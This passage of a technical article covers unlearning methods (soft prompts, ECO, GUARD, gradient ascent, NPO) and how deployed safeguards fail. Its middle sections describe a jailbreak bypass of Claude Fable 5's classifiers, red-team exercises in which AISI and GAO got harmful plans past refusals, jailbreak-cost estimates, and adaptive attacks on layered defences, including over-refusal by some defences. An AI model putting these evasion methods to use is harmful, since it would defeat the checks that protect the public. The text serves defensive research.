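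| Data | Forget set, before and after | Retain set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 99.7% → 13.0% | 99.9% → 99.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 99.5% → 55.0% | 99.3% → 89.7% |
| Hazardous and harmless science questions | 98.1% → 5.4% | 99.7% → 99.4% |

The vectors separate the two kinds of request and also work on new ones. Accuracy on hazardous questions that were not in the training data fell from 62.7% to 3.2%. The method worked less well on the long Yelp reviews, and Bhaila and colleagues suspect that the extra context makes forgetting harder.

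These scores do not look like forgetting, though. Before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the hazardous questions, it got 26.8% of them right, about what guessing gives. The score of 5.4% is lower than ignorance would produce because the soft prompt steers the model towards an empty label, which the test counts as wrong. The problem is clearer with the film reviews. A model can usually tell whether a review is favourable without having seen it before, and the fine-tuned model was right about 96% of the time on reviews it had not trained on. A retrained reference would probably score close to that on the forget set too, far above 13%.

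The comparison with weight edits has the same flaw, because Bhaila and colleagues count a lower score on the forget set as better. One of the edits they tested trains the model to do worse on the forget set while doing well on the retain set. It lowered the score on the hazardous questions to 27.2%, very close to the model's score before it had learned them. Measured against a retrained reference, this edit did better than SPUL on those questions.

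Training a soft prompt also takes more computation than the number of trained values suggests, because working out each change to the vectors still requires calculations through the whole model. One pass over the film reviews took around 1,020 seconds of processor time, about the same as the weight edits that used both data sets, and SPUL trained for ten passes while the edits had one. But training a soft prompt needs less memory. Bhaila and colleagues could train one for a 13-billion-parameter model on hardware that could not fully fine-tune the model. A company can also keep one copy of the model and switch between soft prompts for different forget sets.

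### Noise in the user's own request

Liu and colleagues built a guard called Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), which does have a classifier. ECO adds noise to the embeddings of requests that the classifier flags, and the large model answers the corrupted prompt.

The classifier estimates $p_f$, the probability that the request concerns the forget set. Liu and colleagues either choose the threshold that gives the fewest errors on a separate set of labelled requests, or use conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting a threshold from a target error rate. The simplest alternative would be a threshold of 0.5.

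Conformal prediction first gives each request in the separate set a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. For a target error rate of 5%, it sets a cut-off $\hat q$ that roughly 95% of these scores do not exceed. For a new request, it scores each possible label the same way and keeps every label that scores at most $\hat q$, so it sometimes keeps both "forget" and "retain". ECO corrupts the request whenever "forget" is among the labels kept.

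In an example from the paper, $\hat q$ is 0.93 and the classifier gives "forget" a probability of 0.18. The surprise for "forget" is 0.82 and for "retain" 0.18. Both are below 0.93, so ECO keeps both labels and corrupts the request, even though the classifier thought it was probably harmless. The rule works out as

$$\text{corrupt if } p_f \ge 1 - \hat q$$

which here means any probability of 0.07 or more. This caution helps most when the classifier has had little to learn from. In one test it had seen only two chemistry questions from WMDP. With the ordinary calibrated threshold it missed 27% of the hazardous questions, and with conformal prediction 13%. In exchange, false positives on general benchmarks rose from 0.3% to 8.4%. The 5% target applies only to requests that resemble the calibration data, which is why the miss rate could be well above it.

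### Choosing the amount of noise

ECO changes only the first of the thousands of numbers in each token's embedding. If $e_{t,1}$ is that number for token $t$, the model receives

$$\tilde e_{t,1} = e_{t,1} + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is random noise that is usually no larger than a few times $\sigma$. Earlier research had suggested that changing a few numbers per embedding was enough to steer a model's output. With too little noise, the model still understands the question and answers it correctly.

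The developer looks for the $\sigma$ at which the model behaves most like one that has never learned the topic. No such model is available for comparison, so the developer sets a target $\hat v$ for each measure of behaviour. For four-option questions, the target is an accuracy of 0.25. The distance from the target is

$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \left| m_i(\sigma) - \hat v_i \right|$$

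where $M$ is the set of measures and $m_i(\sigma)$ is the result on measure $i$ with noise of strength $\sigma$.

Ordinary training would calculate the slope of this distance by working backwards through the model. ECO estimates the slope from outside, by trying a slightly larger and a slightly smaller $\sigma$:

$$\hat\nabla d = \frac{d(\sigma_k + \mu) - d(\sigma_k - \mu)}{2\mu}, \qquad \sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta \hat\nabla d$$

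Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.4. With a strength of 1.1 the model gets 45% of the questions right, a distance of 0.20 from the target. With 0.9 it gets 55% right, a distance of 0.30. The estimated slope is

$$\frac{0.20 - 0.30}{2 \times 0.1} = -0.5$$

and the new strength is $1 - 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 1.2$. More noise brought the model closer to guessing, so the search increases the noise and tries again around 1.2. Each step needs only the model's answers, and there is only one number to learn.

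For the WMDP tests, Liu and colleagues ran this search only on Zephyr-7B, using 100 questions written by GPT-4. They then used the same $\sigma$ for every other model.

### ECO and RMU on the same questions

The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy in per cent. MMLU tests a broad range of school and university subjects, so the model's score on it should stay the same.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
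|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

ECO brings accuracy closer to random guessing than RMU does on all three hazardous subjects, and it does not lower the MMLU score. The large gap in chemistry calls for some caution because Liu and colleagues tested the edited models released by RMU's developers instead of running RMU themselves. They mention the data available for unlearning as a possible reason why the chemistry knowledge survived. ECO's classifier also had an advantage because it trained on either a tenth of the real WMDP questions or imitations of them, while RMU used no questions.

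A harder test was to forget one subject and keep the subject closest to it. When the target was law, RMU cut accuracy on jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it unchanged at 74.1%. The ECO result is hard to reconcile with another in the same paper, where the law classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions. Corrupting those eight questions should have lowered accuracy by a few points.

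Liu and colleagues say they tested ECO on 100 models. The WMDP results cover 90 of them, 68 general models and 22 that specialise in biology, chemistry or programming. All 90 scored close to 25% with ECO. Among the specialists, a medical model with 70 billion parameters had the highest biology score before ECO, and its score fell from 79.2% to 23.7%.

### What a score near 25% measures

It is tempting to read this as the removal of knowledge from 90 models. But ECO changed none of their weights. If $a$ is the original model's accuracy and $m$ is the share of hazardous questions that the classifier misses, the guarded system scores about

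$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot 0.25$$

The model answers the questions the classifier misses as accurately as before and guesses on the rest. With a perfect classifier, $m$ is 0 and every model scores 25%, which is why accuracy after ECO does not depend on accuracy before it.

For the medical model, a classifier that misses 4% of the questions gives

$$0.04 \times 0.792 + 0.96 \times 0.25 \approx 0.27$$

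and one that misses 27%, like the one that had seen two chemistry questions, gives about 0.40. The model is the same in both cases. Without the noise it would score 79.2% again. The unchanged MMLU score is likewise a fact about the classifier, which flagged few or none of the MMLU questions.

The results therefore depend on how well the classifier works. Every test question began with a line naming its subject, and Thaker and colleagues found that an early version of the classifier used only this line and ignored the question itself. Real users don't begin their requests with a subject heading, so that version could have scored perfectly on the benchmark and been useless in practice. Liu and colleagues then generated 3,000 new training problems without the subject line.

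They also tested a TOFU classifier on questions that people had rewritten to be harder to recognise. It missed 1.5% of the reworded questions and 7.5% of those surrounded by text typical of jailbreaks. After extra training on difficult examples, it missed only 1.75% of the jailbreak-style questions. Unlike Anthropic's red-teamers, none of these people made repeated attempts to get past the classifier.

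### Do the answers look like ignorance?

On TOFU, Liu and colleagues used forget quality to check how closely ECO imitates the retrained reference. Forget quality is the p-value of the statistical test that compares the two models' truth ratios. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, while researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of one.

With 20 authors to forget, Llama-2-7B scored 0.58 with ECO, 0.97 with a variant of ECO that sets some numbers in the embeddings to zero instead of adding noise, and 0.0000 with no guard. By this measure, ECO imitates the reference closely, and much more closely than the weight edits in the same comparison. The best of those edits scored 0.18 and ruined the model.

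However, a person reading the answers could tell this model from a retrained one. When asked which awards an invented author had won, the model behind ECO replied "? I'm just an award giver." A retrained model would make up a plausible award. Another question got an empty reply. The noise version's answers overlapped with the true answers by only 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the reference, which at least answers in the expected form. The truth ratio does not detect this because it uses the probabilities of answers supplied by the test, not the answers the model writes.

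### Forbidding the words

Deng and colleagues designed GUARD to keep the answers readable. It leaves the request alone and intervenes while the model is writing.

GUARD first uses a small classifier to decide whether the request concerns the forget set. The classifier's input is a language model's activations, averaged over the request. If the classifier flags the request, GUARD searches a stored copy of the forget set for the answer that best fits the request and extracts that answer's key phrases as the forbidden phrases. For a question about Odile Tarn's birth, the forbidden phrase would be "14 March 1957".

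The model then writes its answer by beam search. Ordinary generation follows a single text, adding one token at a time. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts, seven in this case, extends each of them in several ways and keeps the best seven again. GUARD ranks each extension by the cost

$$C = -\log P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) + \text{penalty}$$

so an improbable next token is expensive, and a low cost is good. If the text now ends in a forbidden phrase or the beginning of one, the penalty is infinite and GUARD discards that text. It also discards a text whose latest word is too close in meaning to a forbidden one, according to a small model that compares meanings. Words that are only slightly similar receive a small penalty. The answer is then the most probable text that avoids the forbidden content.

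For example, the original model describes the invented author's father as a civil engineer, and a retrained model describes him as a respected teacher. With GUARD, the model describes him as unemployed, which is false but a normal answer to the question.

With two authors to forget, GUARD reached a forget quality of 0.16 on Llama-2-7B, while in-context unlearning, a plain instruction and an output filter all scored below 0.001. GUARD's overlap with the true answers was 0.39, close to the reference's 0.41. On Falcon3-7B, a newer model, the plain instruction did better, with a forget quality of 0.10 compared with 0.05 for GUARD. Deng and colleagues did not compare GUARD with ECO.

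The forget quality on Llama-2-7B dropped to 0.00002 with ten authors and to less than a millionth with twenty, so the test could easily distinguish the guarded model from the reference. Part of the drop comes from the test itself, because a larger sample reveals smaller differences, and twenty authors supply 400 questions while two supply only 40. The score of 0.16 with two authors may therefore reflect the small sample more than the quality of the imitation.

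On the news articles in MUSE, GUARD suppressed more knowledge than retraining removes. With GUARD, the model scored 4.9 on knowledge of the forgotten articles, compared with 33.1 for a retrained model, which can answer some of the questions from other sources. Another test measures whether an outsider can tell that the articles were in the training data, and its ideal score is zero. The untouched model scored −99.8 and the model with GUARD scored 109.6, so the articles still stood out, but in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues warn that this measure is unreliable.

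Storing the answers is also a problem, because the operator has to keep Tarn's date of birth on file to stop the model from revealing it. Keeping a copy may be acceptable for a copyrighted book that the operator has bought, but it makes little sense when someone has asked the operator to delete their data.

GUARD also depends on finding the right entry. If the search returns the wrong one, GUARD forbids the wrong words, and the model can still use the words that should have been blocked. For reworded TOFU questions, the search found the right entry 95% of the time with two authors in the forget set and 91% with twenty. A second model that re-ranked the best matches raised these rates to 97% and 96%.

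### The cost per request

All of these methods add some work when a request arrives, and most need new training when the developer wants to cover another topic.

| Method | Added work per request | To cover a new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A few dozen more words for the model to read | Lengthen the instruction |
| Name search | A text search of the answer | Add the name |
| Filter using a language model | Another model reads the answer | Change its question or retrain it |
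| Soft prompt | 30 more vectors for the model to read | Train new vectors |
| ECO | A small classifier reads the request | Retrain the classifier |
| GUARD | A small classifier; for flagged requests, also a search and seven texts at once | Retrain the classifier and store the answers |

Liu and colleagues timed ECO with Llama-2-7B. The classifier added 3 to 10 milliseconds to a multiple-choice question and 21 milliseconds to a passage that took almost three seconds to write. The slowdown was worst for a question about a forgotten TOFU author, which took 164 milliseconds instead of 79 because another small model had to find the names in the request. The classifier's delay is the same whatever the size of the guarded model, so it adds proportionally less to the response time of larger models.

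GUARD's search takes between 0.1 and 8.4 milliseconds, depending on whether the second model re-ranks the matches. Beam search takes the most computation, since the model has to work on seven texts instead of one, but it runs only on flagged requests. If one request in 1,000 is flagged and takes seven times as much computation as usual, the average rises by 0.6%, plus the computation for the classifier. A soft prompt needs no classifier, but its 30 vectors go in front of every request. If a typical request and its answer total 600 tokens, the model has 5% more tokens to process each time.

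## How do guards fail once a model is in public use?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, and as Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's stronger safeguards keep those abilities from its users.

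### Rerouting and the safety margin

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can also cause a fallback. The weaker model can help with most legitimate questions, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete high-risk requests.

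Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Breaking into a system is high-risk dual use, because criminals do it but so do professionals hired to test a company's defences. Looking for flaws that other models can already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. To make that more likely, it also has them block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, which it calls the safety margin.

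Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and harmful ones normally score above 0.7. If it blocks requests that score above 0.7, an attacker only has to disguise a request well enough to lower its score slightly. If it blocks requests that score above 0.3, the same disguise fails, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that its weapons classifiers flagged in earlier tests, since a session can contain many exchanges. But if each session had 20 exchanges and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would mean 0.25% of exchanges, five times the earlier rate.

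Some users also hit fallbacks far more often than average. At first, almost every biology question triggered one. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because they kept getting the weaker model instead. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Those testers could at least find out that a switch had happened. For some questions about AI research, the safeguards initially changed the model's behaviour without notice, so users could not tell a guarded answer from a poor one. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic replaced these safeguards on June 11 with a classifier like those for other topics.

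### The bypass and the export controls

On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the controls. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

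Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

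When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Someone who tries the technique now may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop the request. The new classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked for flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find. Anthropic's comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so we cannot tell from it whether the technique would have worked for such flaws.

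Outsiders had been claiming since the first days that they could bypass the guards. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, treats the restriction on cyberattacks as simply broken. When SecurityWeek asked about another claim, by an AI researcher, Anthropic replied that the researcher had only got the model to continue after it had refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models. Anthropic said the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses had not failed.

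Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a bypass. In the Amazon case, the safeguards let through something Anthropic had set them to block, so it is fair to say they failed. Whether the failure was dangerous depends on what an attacker could have got elsewhere. Anthropic has published evidence on that point, but it also had the most to lose from a different result. It reports that the government's own testers consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is again a secondhand account.

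### Rating a bypass

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0, for informational findings, to 4, for critical ones, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the initial level:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
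| Capability gain | The output takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes less effort and less skill with language models to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

Reviewers can raise the initial level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

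If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated level 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have received a higher rating, but the same jailbreak would get a zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably get a zero too. That makes sense as a ranking of harm, but it is a poor measure of how well the guard works, because a technique that gets past a classifier on an easy task may also get past it on a hard one. The breadth score is supposed to capture this, but breadth isn't scored if the demonstration used a task that other models can do. A reviewer would have to notice the problem and raise the level.

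### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the safeguards of leading models for several years, often in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. An expert needed only 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to get one model to answer forbidden biology questions. Doing the same with a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

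AISI has kept finding ways past the guards. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. In February, AISI had announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the search for jailbreaks, the hours experts need to find one become a less useful measure of safety.

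The long times also apply only to topics the developer worked hard to protect. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition run by AISI and the company Gray Swan, a model's score on the GPQA science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Dedicated classifiers and additional training made far more difference.

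The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests in spring 2026 and released the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the testers got usable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours. Two of the chatbots gave information on building and detonating a bomb, and the other two on attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

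GAO was concerned that the chatbots put existing information together into plans in hours, while a person would have needed weeks or months. The tests probably did not include Fable 5, which came out in June. They covered ordinary explosives, drones and firearms, which are outside the scope of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, so the result fits AISI's finding that protection is much weaker outside a few priority topics.

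Protection also varies between companies. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four consumer chatbots in long conversations about the harms that Canada's online safety law covers. About one in three attacks led to harmful content. When they put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start, and ChatGPT was somewhere in between.

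FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how such differences affect an attacker's costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it automatically combined known jailbreak components and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It classed an attack as universal if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and it calculated the cost of finding one.

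| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cybersecurity |

FAR.AI's result is better evidence for Fable 5's safeguards than Anthropic's own statements, because FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions. But the test assumed an attacker who makes little effort. When attackers had real expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks rose tenfold for some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so its result does not show that any model is secure.

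### Harmless requests and alarming words

Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked harmless questions along with dangerous ones. Anthropic could not yet separate the two precisely enough, and it estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so it released Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked. The retraining of August 7 cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, so most questions about symptoms or lab results should now get through. But Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists can't rely on Fable 5.

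Such cases are hard to classify. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A drug developer or a poisoner could ask for help with similar work, and the wording of their requests may be identical.

Other false positives come from the wording alone. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using real questions from users and harmless questions that contain sensitive words. The defences consistently refused more of the questions with sensitive words than of the real questions. One defence, which makes the model examine a request before answering, lowered the share of unsafe requests that Google's Gemma-2-9B accepted from 11% to zero, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the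 harmless questions with sensitive words. Another defence, which rewords the request first, rarely caused refusals. But with it Gemma accepted 21% of unsafe requests, almost twice as many as with no defence, probably because the rewording kept the harmful intent.

Probes can also pick up irrelevant features. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, trained a probe on activations from an early layer of a model. The probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It had apparently learned to recognise where a text came from more than whether it was harmful.

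### Layers that fail together

If every guard misses something, an obvious solution is to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose one layer lets through a share $p_1$ of attacks and another lets through $p_2$. The share that gets through both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures on the same prompts and $s_i$ measures how much the results of layer $i$ vary from prompt to prompt. If each layer misses 10% and the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the figure is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.055$, or 5.5%.

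Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is relatively easy to jailbreak. One filter blocks text to which the model assigns low probability, and another looks for unusual tokens. Two probes read the model's activations. A guard classifier with 8 billion parameters checks the request and the answer. An added instruction primes the model to refuse harmful requests. The last layer queries the model with several slightly altered copies of the request and takes a vote. An automated attack built with knowledge of the defence then searched for ways to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

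The table gives results for the main layers. The first set of harmless prompts has 100 counterparts to the harmful requests, and the second has 400 prompts from OR-Bench.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless counterparts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% | 16% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% | 25% |
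| Instruction that primes refusal | 75% | 39% | 86% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Six layers, no guard classifier | 57% | 82% | Not tested |

The instruction had the worst results. It blocked none of these attacks, yet it made the model refuse 39% of one harmless set and 86% of the other. It did cut the success of a cruder attack from 32% to 13%, so a developer who tested it only against that attack would have thought it worthwhile.

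The performance of the filter for improbable text also depended on the attack. It blocked every prompt in the cruder attack, which added an odd string of characters to the request, but none of the prompts written in fluent language. The middle-layer probe caught 89% of harmful requests in their original wording and none after the attacker rewrote them. Even the guard classifier's 3% attack success rate rose to 19% with a different automated attacker that had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

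The layers other than the guard classifier tended to fail on the same harmful requests, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack several times against the model with no defence, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of layers was clearly above that level, so the correlations alone don't show that the layers share a weakness. Most of the agreement disappeared once they accounted for how easy it was to get the undefended model to answer each request.

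These correlations come from attacks that the software tailored to each layer. The formula requires both layers to face the same prompts, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran 800 attack prompts through every layer. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures matched perfectly. The guard classifier blocked 786.

The layers affect one another, because some change the prompt or answer that others then examine. Based on the results for single layers, 47% of attacks should have got past the six layers without the guard classifier, but 57% did. The complete stack also refused 23 of the 100 harmless counterparts that no single layer had refused.

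The figures themselves don't carry over to commercial systems, which have stronger models and carefully tuned thresholds. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier did better than either alone, but it was tested on recorded attacks, whereas the attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment could adapt to each layer. A developer has to attack the whole set of guards to find out how well it works.

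### When someone else holds the weights

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without any of the guard layers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, leaving out all seven layers raised the attacker's success rate from 2% to 74%. AISI adds that the developer can no longer repair anything, because a new classifier can't be added to copies that others hold.

Anthropic has not released Fable 5's weights. If someone stole them, they would have a model with the abilities of Mythos 5 and none of the classifiers, and they could probably undo its training to refuse cheaply. A company that relies on guards therefore also has to prevent theft, because a better classifier does not protect against misuse of stolen weights.

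### Repairs and costs

Anthropic aims to make bypasses of Fable 5's guards either narrow or very resource-intensive, and to detect and stop those that succeed. It never promised that the model would withstand every attack. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study the bypasses.

The Amazon case supports part of this argument, because Anthropic had a new classifier in use 18 days after the directive without changing the model. The repair is incomplete, though. If a technique has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects the remaining answers to lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring may detect so many attempts. But GAO's testers reached their goal even after safeguards had triggered.

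Repairs can also make a guard block harmless requests. The quickest way to stop a newly reported bypass is to block more, and it takes longer to work out which of those blocks are unnecessary. Anthropic needed two months to narrow the biology classifier. In cybersecurity, where it had just widened the guard, overblocking lasted into the autumn. Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the areas where its false positive rates were lowest in September 2026, which do not include cybersecurity. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had warned that safeguards require continuous development.

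Whether the cost of finding a jailbreak deters misuse depends on the attacker. FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 for Fable 5 is a minimum, but a government or a well-funded group could easily pay that much. Only the first person to find a jailbreak has to bear the full cost, and a $14,000 jailbreak shared by 100 people costs $140 per person. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when they notice a jailbreak before it spreads, and weakest against someone who keeps one secret and rarely uses it.

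An attacker can also avoid a guard by using a less protected model, such as an open one, once that model can do the same job. Until then, a guard on the most capable model is still useful. AISI calls the time before other models catch up an adaptation buffer, in which defenders can fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. For models released up to October 2025, it estimated that closed models led open ones by four to eight months.

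## How does unlearning change the weights?

Unlike a guard, unlearning changes the model's weights, in most methods by fine-tuning. As with soft prompts, the training software makes small changes that lower a penalty, called the loss. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The methods differ mainly in the loss they use.

### Running training backwards

In ordinary training, the loss is large when the model gives the training text a low probability. The simplest way to unlearn is to push this loss up on the forget set, a method called gradient ascent. Write $x$ for a question in the forget set, $y$ for its answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives that answer. Gradient ascent minimises

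$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. For the invented author Odile Tarn, each step makes "14 March 1957" a less probable answer to a question about Tarn's birth.

This loss has no lowest value. The logarithm is −0.7 when the date has a probability of 0.5, −5.3 at 0.005 and −115 at $10^{-50}$. The model stops giving the date long before that, but every further step still lowers the loss. Each step also changes the weights that produce all the model's other answers, which get worse as training continues.

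Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget 2 of the 200 authors in TOFU. The model matched the retrained reference most closely after six steps, then diverged drastically. With further training, models wrote gibberish. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicted when to stop.

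Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = \mathcal{L}_{GA} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The new term grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Some versions instead penalise the KL divergence between the edited model's outputs and the original's on the same data.

The two terms often pull the weights in opposite directions. If the forget set's gradient is ten times as long as the retain set's, it largely decides where the weights go. One remedy that Ren and colleagues describe is to divide each gradient by its own length before combining them:

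$$g = \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert} - \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f \rVert}$$

Here $g_r$ and $g_f$ are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the retain set and the forget set. A small step against $g$ lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. But the forget term still has no lowest value, so the updates keep pushing the forget-set loss up for as long as training runs.

### Easing off as the model forgets

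Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method Zhang and colleagues proposed, weakens the push on each answer as the model forgets it. They adapted it from a technique that trains models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats every answer in the forget set as rejected. With $p$ for the answer's probability under the current model and $r$ for its probability under the original, the loss is

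$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{r}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient for each answer is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $p$ equals $r$, and the weight $w$ is 1. Suppose the original model gave Tarn's date of birth a probability of 0.5 and the current one gives it 0.005, so that $p/r$ is 1/100. With $\beta = 1$,

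$$w = \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.01 + 1} \approx 0.02$$

and the date hardly affects the training any more. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio becomes $0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.63$, and $w$ is about 0.77. For gradient ascent the factor is always 1, which NPO approaches as $\beta$ gets smaller.

NPO slows the drift away from the original model without stopping it. Zhang and colleagues proved this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number with NPO, so each tenfold increase in steps adds roughly the same distance.

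In practice NPO also needs a retain term. When the task was to forget 20 TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method compared that kept most of the model's usefulness and had a forget quality above 0.05. After Zhang and colleagues gave the retain term more weight, the method also passed when the task was to forget 180 of the 200 authors.

The edited model gave false answers in the same form as the true ones, much as a retrained model would. The retain term may be partly responsible, since giving it moderate weight also improved forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the term preserves how answers are phrased while NPO removes the specific facts.

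### Scrambling the activations

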